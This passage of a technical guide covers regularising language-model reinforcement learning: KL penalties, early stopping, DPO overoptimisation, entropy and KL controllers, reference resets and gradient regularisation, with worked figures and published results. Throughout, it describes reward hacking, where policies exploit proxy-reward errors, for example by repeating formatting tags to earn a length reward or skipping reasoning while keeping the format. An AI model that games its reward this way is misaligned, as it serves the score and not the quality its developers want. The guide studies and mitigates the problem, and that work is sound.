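The curve has the same shape for any positive constants, because $R(d)/R(d^*) = u(1-\ln u)$ with $u = d/d^*$. Stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses 15% of the possible gain, while going to four times the best KL loses 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early rather than late. The proxy score does not show when the peak has passed, since it kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. The formula does not hold at the very start of training, where it gives an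 infinite slope.

The peak depends strongly on the reward model. In these experiments, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, but $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell as the proxy grew. In the worked case, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats.

More preference data also helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also analysed a simplified setting in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

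$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$, divergence beyond 7.1 nats cannot raise this limit with 600 comparisons, and with 300,000 the figure is 13.3 nats. Five hundred times as much data therefore less than doubles the useful divergence, and raises the limit on the gain by 37%.

The measured peaks followed the square root of $\ln M$ closely, although for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model without training a policy. Their figures in nats do not apply to PPO, which needs far more divergence for the same gain.

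### Whether a KL penalty beats early stopping

Gao's team set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments. When they varied it, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed about the same. The penalty worked like early stopping, because a penalised run levelled off at a divergence that an unpenalised run passed through with about the same gold score. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

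Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO also limits each update, which slows drift from the initial model even without a KL penalty.

An idealised update shows why early stopping and a KL penalty might be equivalent. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. After $n$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{n\eta r}$, which is the KL-penalised optimum for $\beta = 1/(n\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, unpenalised training in the four-response example reaches the optimum for $\beta = 1$ after 10 steps and the optimum for $\beta = 0.2$ after 50. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that the penalty shrinks the set of allowed policies, but training still maximises the same faulty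 score within that set.

Real gradient updates do not follow this path exactly, so a penalty can still make a difference. In their AlpacaFarm chat experiments, Ackermann's team stopped every run early, at a point chosen by its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter model still did nearly nine points better with a KL penalty. The team tried two coefficients for the penalised run and did not compare the runs at equal KL, so the result favours combining early stopping with a KL penalty but does not show that the penalty improved the frontier.

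Their experiment with reference resets is a stronger challenge to the idea that only distance matters. Every 200 updates, they replaced the reference model with the current policy. In theory, $k$ such periods with coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimum as one long run with coefficient $\beta/k$. But when they trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a gold reward model, no fixed coefficient matched the resets. At a similar proxy reward, the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score.

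The final gold-judged win rate for Pythia 1B was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.0% and 82.5%. Ackermann's team suggest that the extra updates lead the policy to regions where the reward changes less sharply and is more accurate. Whatever the cause, true reward can depend on the path the policy takes during training as well as on how far it moves.

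In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also used a gold reward model. In their sweep on Pythia 1B, higher KL coefficients kept the policy close to the reference but limited exploration. Their method gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would change the sign of its advantage. It had the highest gold-judged win rate in most settings.

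The divergence at which quality falls can also differ between policies. Gao's team found that quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term, reports severe overoptimisation in Pythia 2.8B at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1B and 6.9B models. A KL limit that worked for one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

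### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also get worse when the policy moves too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to write summaries. They used DPO and two variants: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

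Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao's formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow Gao's formula. IPO overoptimised less than the other two methods, and the smallest model drifted furthest at the same settings.

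Most of the 6.9B runs that Rafailov and colleagues tracked at low $\beta$ performed best within the first quarter of the data. A developer who tested them only after a full pass would have blamed the low $\beta$ for damage that early stopping could have prevented.

The training log doesn't show how much $\beta$ lowers output quality in DPO either. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so someone has to judge the generated text to measure this.

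### Compare runs fairly

To compare regularisers fairly, the developer sweeps each one's coefficient, including zero, and saves several checkpoints from every run. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts, and a judge not used in training scores the answers. The developer then plots that score against KL and, separately, against diversity, and takes the upper edge of the points in each plot as the frontier.

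*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots such a frontier for PPO and a new algorithm by varying the KL coefficient. The curves nearly coincide, and the paper attributes most of the remaining difference to noise. The comparison uses only the end of each run. A reward model scored the answers, so the results do not show how the algorithms compare on human judgement.

Comparing only final checkpoints can reverse a ranking. Gao's team found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Suppose one run drifts at that rate, a second has a penalty that slows its drift, and both follow the worked curve above.

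| Updates | No penalty: KL | No penalty: gold gain | Penalty: KL | Penalty: gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.85 |

The unpenalised run is ahead after 1,000 updates but far behind by 2,000. It produces the best checkpoint, although the two runs have the same gain at equal KL. Even if the penalty lowered the gain by 10% at every KL, the penalised run would still be ahead at 2,000 updates, with a gain of 0.77 against 0.55.

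What to hold equal when comparing regularisers depends on the decision the comparison will inform. Comparing at equal KL tests whether one regulariser produces better policies at the same distance from the reference. This works best for variants of one algorithm. Picking the best of 1,000 samples raises KL by only 5.9 nats, while PPO raises it much more for a similar gain. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting quality. Gao's team therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. They found that the curves for PPO and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

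Comparisons at equal diversity should include a baseline with a higher sampling temperature, which requires no training. Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO this way. Their quality measures included Arena-Hard (500 mostly technical requests, with GPT-4o-mini as judge) and a separately trained reward model.

For a team with a fixed budget, it is most useful to compare methods at equal compute, which should include the runs spent on tuning. Such a team may be able to use a better reward instead of a regulariser. In Ackermann's maths experiments, a model trained with a gradient penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge performed as well as an unregularised model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The regularised run took 84 minutes and the unregularised run took 88.

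A team can also spend its budget on fresh preference labels. If it divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gain in Gao's formula rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k$. The best $d$ and the gain at that distance both become $k$ times as large. This assumes that the constants stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, which Gao's team did not test.

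### Response length changes the KL divergence

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

If a policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats at every token, its divergence is 5 nats for 100-token answers and 20 nats for 400-token answers. On the worked curve, 5 nats would be well short of the peak and 20 nats would be right at it. A run whose answers get longer therefore moves to the right on the plot even if its divergence per token stays the same, and a run whose answers get shorter can look safer than it is.

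Dividing KL by length does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a policy has changed only how it chooses the first word, by 2 nats. The average is then 0.02 nats per token for a 100-token answer and 0.005 for a 400-token answer, although the change is the same. Reporting total KL, KL per token and average length together is better. Computing KL over only the first 100 tokens of every response also makes the comparison fair, as long as few responses are shorter than that.

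Length also affects the penalty itself. Shah and colleagues sum the estimates over tokens, so a longer response gets a larger penalty. Code that averages over tokens removes this dependence on length, so the same coefficient can produce a much weaker penalty in one training library than in another.

### Other things that distort the comparison

Judges and reward models often prefer longer answers, so a regulariser that keeps answers short may seem to lower quality. Rafailov's team added a length correction to DPO, which changed the frontier and gave worse results at low KL but did not stop overoptimisation. They also found that length explained more of DPO's implicit reward when the KL budget was small. So even under a strong penalty, the policy's gains may come only from longer answers. Comparing answers of similar length, or using a win rate adjusted for length, reduces the effect of length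 on the results.

Sampling temperature can create or hide a loss of reward. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a regularised policy gives the correct one a probability of 0.70, while an unregularised policy gives it 0.95.

| Sampling temperature | Regularised | Unregularised | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 99.7% | 15 points |
| Always the most likely answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |

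Lowering the sampling temperature helps the regularised policy more because its outputs vary more to begin with. Shah's team tested every model at its training temperature. As with diversity, a second test at the temperature users will get shows the loss in reward that they would notice.

A gold reward model can also misjudge answers. In the riddle about holes and water, Gao's gold model scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and an answer about a pothole at 0.55. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect. Having people rate a sample of answers from several points on the frontier would test whether they agree with the gold model's ranking.

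Results also vary between random seeds. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ackermann's team repeated the whole process three times, from supervised training through reward modelling to tuning. They used GPT-4.1-Nano as the judge for win rates.

| Method | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

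Across the three runs, resets came last twice and first once. The KL penalty's results range over 13 points, far more than the gap between methods in any single run. Comparing methods within each run removes much of this variation. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every run, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, while the difference between resets and the plain KL penalty ranged from −2.8 to +3.9. The time to the chosen checkpoint also varied, from 20 to 41 minutes for the KL penalty.

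Choosing the coefficient with the best measured win rate also adds bias. If five coefficients are equally good and each measured win rate has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five will look about 2.3 points better than it is, on average. Researchers can correct for this by giving the baseline the same number of tuning attempts, for example with different learning rates, and retesting the chosen settings with new seeds and prompts.

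### Published prices

Few experiments report results for several coefficients. Ackermann and colleagues did so for the gradient penalty on Pythia 1B, using a reward model trained on gold labels and the gold model as judge. The win rate was 48.7% at a strength of 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001, 55.5% at 0.003 and 47.6% at 0.01. The best setting beat both extremes by about 10 points, so strengthening the penalty improved the win rate up to a point, though the team ran only one seed per setting.

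In two sweeps that scored models by checking their answers, performance also peaked at a moderate setting. *Building Math Agents* varied DPO's $\beta$ and trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Slocum and colleagues varied $\alpha/\beta$ in Soft Preference Learning, training on general preference pairs and testing on hard GSM8K problems.

The clearest case of a regulariser reducing reward comes from Ackermann's experiment with a verifiable reward, where a KL penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy by eight points under a rule-based check. The standard deviation across three seeds was only about one point, so chance does not explain the drop. But the team reused the coefficient of 0.05 from their reward-model experiments without tuning it, so a smaller one might have reduced accuracy less.

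## Choose the coefficients and diagnose a run

Developers can't tell in advance which regulariser a run needs or how strong it should be, so the safest approach is to start with as few regularisers as possible and add others one at a time.

### A working order

The first run should have no KL penalty, imitation loss or entropy bonus, to show what goes wrong first and how soon. With a learned reward, this run is only for diagnosis, since the policy will probably come to exploit the reward. Checkpoints should be frequent, and the logs should include the proxy reward, the score from a judge that training doesn't use, KL divergence from the initial model, entropy, response length and scores on a few benchmarks that the reward doesn't cover.

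KL can rise during a healthy run. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B on a verifiable reward with no KL penalty, and describes its curves as healthy. The reward climbs over about a million episodes, while the KL rises and then fluctuates. But a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

The next step is to add only the term that targets the observed problem. If the judge's score falls while the proxy reward rises, that term is a KL penalty. If scores on benchmarks outside the reward fall, it is an imitation loss on text from those areas. If responses to the same prompt become too alike, the sampling temperature is worth checking before adding an entropy bonus. In the verifiable-reward runs of the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), entropy at a temperature of 0.6 either started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps. A temperature of 1.0 made early learning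 faster.

The new term's coefficient should first be swept over factors of ten, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, then in finer steps around the best value. When Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL penalty for Pythia 1B, they compared six values between 0.03 and 0.08. A range this narrow makes sense only once the order of magnitude is known.

The test set must be large enough to rank the runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

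If one term isn't enough, it helps to compare runs with neither term, each alone, and both, then retest the first term's coefficient at a third and three times its value. In the four-response example, adding an entropy bonus made a previously safe KL penalty too weak. The best learning rate also depends on the regulariser. In Ackermann's chat experiments, it was $5\times10^{-6}$ with a gradient penalty and $3\times10^{-6}$ with the other methods.

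### Why published coefficients do not carry over

A coefficient converts nats into points of reward, so its effect depends on how the code measures both. Suppose a published recipe uses $\beta = 0.05$, rewards with a standard deviation of 1, responses of 100 tokens, and a penalty on the KL summed over tokens. A second team has rewards with a standard deviation of 4 and responses of 400 tokens, and its code penalises the KL averaged over tokens.

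| Difference | Adjustment | Equivalent $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Published recipe | | 0.05 |
| Rewards four times as spread out | × 4 | 0.20 |
| Responses four times as long | ÷ 4 | 0.05 |
| KL averaged over 400 tokens | × 400 | 20 |

If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, the published coefficient of 0.05 gives a penalty of $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$, a quarter of a standard deviation of reward. The second team's penalty is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, which is also a quarter of a standard deviation of its reward. If the second team had copied the published coefficient, its penalty would have been 400 times too weak.

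The length adjustment assumes that both teams want to allow the same drift per token. The last adjustment applies only when the code averages the KL but not the reward term, because averaging both over the same tokens leaves their balance unchanged. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation $s$. When the loss has a separate KL term, this has the same effect as using $\beta s$ with the original rewards, so prompts whose responses get similar rewards have a weaker penalty relative to their reward.

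### Controllers for KL divergence

Even in the same code, a fixed coefficient does not fix how far the policy drifts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

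$$\beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t, \qquad e_t = \min\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ D_t/D^* - 1)\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the measured KL divergence and $D^*$ is the target. The error $e_t$ is the relative gap between them, clipped to between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2% in that update. At that maximum rate, $\beta$ takes 35 updates to double and about 117 to rise tenfold. A run of 2,000 updates leaves time to correct a bad starting value, but a run of 100 may not.

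Some libraries, such as OpenDILab in its *kl controller*, replace the 0.1 with $n/H$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $H$ is the horizon setting. A horizon of 10,240 reproduces Ziegler's rate if each of the 1,024 responses in a batch counts as a step, but if the whole batch counts as one step, the controller adjusts the coefficient about a thousand times more slowly.

*Pixelis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, adjusts $\beta$ with a PID controller to keep the KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. The controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If the KL jumps from 0.15 to 0.25, the default settings raise $\beta$ by 4.5% in the first step. This figure ignores the smoothing applied to the KL measurements.

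Targets need to be chosen as carefully as coefficients. One of Ziegler's experiments used a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or 0.33 nats per token. The Pixelis target is lower per token, at 0.15 nats, but amounts to 150 nats over a 1,000-token response.

A developer who wants a ceiling instead of a target can set a constraint, $\mathrm{KL} \le K$, and enforce it with a multiplier $\lambda$ that takes the place of $\beta$:

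$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{KL}_t - K)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ responds. While the policy stays below the ceiling, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the penalty disappears. If the policy exceeds the ceiling, $\lambda$ rises until the policy is back within it.

In the four-response example, a ceiling of 0.21 nats gives $\lambda = 0.5$ at the optimum, so raising the ceiling slightly would increase the proxy reward by about 0.5 per additional nat. Because $\lambda$ measures only the gain in proxy reward, it does not show whether the extra divergence improves the true reward. Raising the ceiling from 0.06 to 0.21 nats increases the proxy reward from 0.95 to 1.05 but lowers the true reward from 0.86 to 0.81.

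*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits each update to a KL budget $\delta$. It estimates the KL divergence $q$ that a proposed update would cause, then multiplies the update by $\sqrt{\delta/q}$, up to a maximum multiplier. An update that would use four times the budget is halved, because KL grows with the square of the step. The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a verifiable reward, using two seeds per setting. Late in training, accuracy was 70.3% with no KL control, 71.0% with a budget of 0.00015 nats per token and 63.4% with a budget ten times larger. A budget that shrank during training gave 71.5%.

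The small gains could be chance, but the drop with the large budget shows that a badly chosen controller can be worse than none. A per-update budget also does not cap total drift. If 800 updates each used 0.00015 nats per token and pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.12 nats per token, and far more if they pointed the same way.

DPO can also adjust $\beta$ during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how the policy would behave at a slightly higher or lower $\beta$ and uses these estimates to choose a value for each preference pair. The batch average of these values becomes the next baseline.

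### Controllers for entropy

The Skywork developers found the entropy bonus highly sensitive to its coefficient and the training data, so they set a target entropy of 0.2 and adjusted the coefficient during training. The coefficient starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target and falls by 0.005 after each step above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so the target acts as a floor and the rule cannot pull high entropy down.

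Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy in both directions without a bonus. They multiply the updates from tokens with positive advantages by $1+\alpha$ and those from tokens with negative advantages by $1-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha_t = K_p\,(H_t - H_{\text{target}}) + K_i \sum_{k<t} (H_k - H_{\text{target}})$$

The gain $K_p$ sets how strongly the controller responds to the current error, and $K_i$ sets how strongly it responds to past errors. With $K_p = 1$ and no past error, $\alpha = -0.1$ when entropy is 0.1 below the target. Rewarded tokens then count 10% less and penalised tokens 10% more.

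The method changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above about 95%. This makes the direction of the entropy change reliable, because reinforcing a likely token usually lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one can raise it. Yang and colleagues prove that entropy converges to the target under their assumptions. The first term is enough when the model learns from its own fresh samples, but with older samples the controller also needs the sum of past errors.

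Like Shen's AEnt, these methods require choosing a target instead of a coefficient. All three teams tested their methods on verifiable rewards. With a learned reward, keeping entropy high can also keep the model producing outputs that exploit flaws in the reward.

### NVIDIA's prolonged-training study

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested several of these controls in a long training run of about 16,000 GPU-hours. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards.

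The team compared plain GRPO with three ways to keep entropy up: a KL penalty of 0.0001, a higher upper clipping limit, and an adaptive entropy bonus that switches on to maintain a target entropy level. Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. All three helped to varying degrees. The adaptive bonus was the most flexible, but its target needed careful calibration, so the team combined the KL penalty with an upper clipping limit of 0.4 in its final recipe.

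*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about visual scenes with a verifiable reward collapsed easily without the penalty, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

The starting model doesn't fully explain when a KL penalty helps. NVIDIA's team suggests that recipes without the penalty suit pretrained models, while models that already reason well benefit from staying close to their starting point. But the Skywork team also started from models that reasoned well, and found that a KL term held back progress, particularly in later stages.

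NVIDIA's run had a similar problem late in training, when the KL term could dominate the loss and updates shrank. The team estimated KL with $k_3$, which may help explain how a coefficient of 0.0001 could have this effect. For a single token that is 10 nats more likely under the reference than under the policy, $k_3$ is about 22,000, so the penalty is 2.2 even with that coefficient.

As a remedy, the team reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients. They first did this after scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, fell sharply. Training then continued with the same settings, and validation scores kept improving. Later resets followed plateaus or jumps in KL.

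Over eight runs, single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 13.9 on code, and the logic puzzle score rose by 54.8. Part of the puzzle gain came from correcting the format of the answers, which the original model had usually got wrong. The team also changed the data, reward, number of samples and maximum length between some runs. The second run provides the clearest evidence for resets because it kept the first run's settings, although, like the other resets, it replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser state at the same time.

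### Whether to reset the reference

A fixed reference penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones. Resetting it removes the penalty on changes the policy has already made, while still discouraging sudden new ones.

In Ackermann's summarisation experiments with a learned reward, resets also helped models other than Pythia 1B. The gold-judged win rate rose from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/k$ in the $k$-th period did better than a fixed $\beta$ but worse than resets. In DPO, resetting the reference changed win rates by less than two points in either direction.

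However, every reset weakens the anchor. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the true reward of the optimum falls from 0.86 after one period to 0.81 after two and −0.30 after five, the same value that a coefficient of 0.2 gives without resets. If the policy has already learned an exploit when the reset happens, the penalty then discourages it from moving away from that exploit.

This risk is smaller with verifiable rewards, like those in NVIDIA's study. With a learned reward, a developer should reset only to a checkpoint that an independent judge has approved, and keep the original model to measure total drift. Ackermann's team also searched a higher range of coefficients (0.2 to 0.4) for Pythia 1B with resets.

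### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes | First checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while held-out quality falls | The policy exploits a reward error, or one part of the reward outweighs the rest | Read the highest-scoring responses; plot each part of the reward separately; look for a jump in gradient size |
| Entropy falls to near zero | Low sampling temperature, repeated updates on each batch, or a narrow set of prompts | Check entropy at the first step; try one update per batch; compare pass@k with the initial model |
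| Entropy rises and text becomes garbled | The entropy bonus or its target is too high, the learning rate is too high, or the generating and training copies of the model disagree | Restart from the last good checkpoint without the bonus; compare the two copies' probabilities for the same tokens |
| Preferred responses lose probability in DPO | Near-identical pairs, or no imitation loss | Plot preferred and rejected log-probabilities separately; sample responses to see what has gained probability |
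| Benchmarks fall while preference scores hold | Forgetting, or a change in answer format | Read the newly wrong answers; retest with worked examples in the prompt |

When the reward is causing the failure, it is better to change the reward before trying a regulariser. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studies training that rewards short correct answers. Adding a penalty for the length of incorrect answers, even one 30 times weaker than the bonus for short correct ones, made the run collapse by step 800. Removing that penalty prevented the collapse. A run counted as collapsed when responses fell below a set length, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Writing down such a rule before training makes runs easier to compare.

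NVIDIA's third run had a similar problem. Responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and did not stop. The team penalised responses that did not end properly, and lengths fell modestly.

Changing the reward can create a new exploit, though. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning but kept the required format. After the team added a reward for length, the model earned it in some responses by repeating the formatting tags.

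The training data can also be the cause. Skywork's developers trained an early 32-billion-parameter model on an existing collection of mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell back to the starting level after 300 steps. Training with the same settings on a more varied and better filtered collection gave better results.

Verma advises looking first at entropy, reward spread and response length together when entropy collapses and then spikes. Some failures are visible only in the generated text. Lambert lists repeated phrases, switches between languages, excessive special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

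### When no coefficient works

Sometimes every KL penalty coefficient makes the policy worse. A small first step away from the reference model improves true reward only if proxy and true reward are positively correlated across that model's responses. They are in the four-response example, but if the reward model scored D at 10 instead of 2, the correlation would be negative and every coefficient would lower the true reward.

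A developer can check the correlation by having a trusted judge score samples from the reference model. Rare exploits are easy to miss, since 100 samples have a 37% chance of not containing D.

The most direct remedy is a better reward model, especially one that learns from the current policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues collected human labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy in 71% of comparisons with one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's responses. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, the new labels made no difference. If new labels are too expensive, stopping at the checkpoint with the best held-out score takes almost no extra work.

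Weight averaging can pull a policy back after it has drifted. Ackermann's team describes Elastic Resets, a 2023 method by Noukhovitch and colleagues that keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, the method replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model.

If each step keeps 99.5% of the previous average, the initial weights still make up 37% of the average after 200 steps. Replacing the policy with this average therefore undoes part of the drift, whereas resetting only the reference does not change the policy. A simpler method is to average the initial and final weights once, after training, and test several proportions. A model made from equal proportions may not behave halfway between the two, so each mixture needs its own evaluation. Ackermann's comparison did not include weight averaging.

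### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation penalises how steeply the expected proxy reward changes with the model's weights, without limiting distance from a reference. If $J_r$ is the expected proxy reward, training maximises

$$J_r - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J_r\|^2$$

The code computes the gradient of the loss, $g$, shifts the weights by a small step $\varepsilon g$, and computes the gradient again, $g'$, on the same responses. It then restores the weights and updates them using $g + \gamma(g'-g)/\varepsilon$. The second term estimates how the gradient changes along its own direction, which avoids computing the full matrix of second derivatives.

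The argument for it is that many exploits are sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in formatting causes a large change in reward. If true quality changes smoothly, a large score gap between two nearly identical responses must be an error. Suppose the true gap is at most 0.5, but the reward model scores the two responses more than 3 apart in 10% of pairs. Ackermann's theorem then implies that the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss is at least 0.022 higher than a perfect model's. The full argument assumes continuous outputs with bell-curve noise, but text is discrete, so the case for language models depends on the experiments.

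The table adds resets, gradient regularisation and two more rows to the earlier comparison of Qwen2.5 models with and without a KL penalty. Chat scores are win rates and mathematics scores are accuracies, both in per cent.

| Task and reward | Size | Before | None | KL | Resets | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
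| Chat, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | | 67.8 |
| MATH, rule-based | 1.5B | 46.3 | 54.8 | | | 57.6 |

Gradient regularisation performed best in every row, and it beat the KL penalty by the most where a language model judged the answers. On MATH, it also spread the improvement more evenly. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it.

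The GSM8K comparison somewhat favours gradient regularisation, because the team tried two learning rates with it and used the better one, while the KL runs used the lower rate. The team did not tune the strength of either penalty on GSM8K, and only the 0.5-billion-parameter results average three seeds. For chat, the team tuned both penalties, and gradient regularisation still beat KL in all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment. Resets beat gradient regularisation in the run with the most accurate reward model.

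In those chat experiments, gradient regularisation also reached its best checkpoint sooner, after 9 to 22 minutes compared with 20 to 41 for the KL penalty. It is therefore reasonable to try next when a learned reward is easy to exploit and a KL penalty limits learning. No one has shown that the advantage holds for much larger models.

The size of the gradient is also worth logging in runs without this penalty. In the unregularised run with a language-model judge, it rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. But a steady gradient does not prove that a run is safe, because a reward model can also overrate a broad range of similar responses. Ackermann's team warns that gradient regularisation could make the exploitation worse in that case.

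### Remove terms that are no longer needed

Lambert calls most regularisers other than the KL penalty "scaffolding", because they stabilise one experimental setup and often disappear from the next model. A regulariser may have been useful even if it was later dropped, since better data, a different starting model or a corrected bug can remove the problem it addressed.

A team should record which failure each regularisation term fixed, and repeat the run without that term whenever the starting model, data or reward changes. If the failure does not return, the team can drop the term and tune one fewer coefficient.
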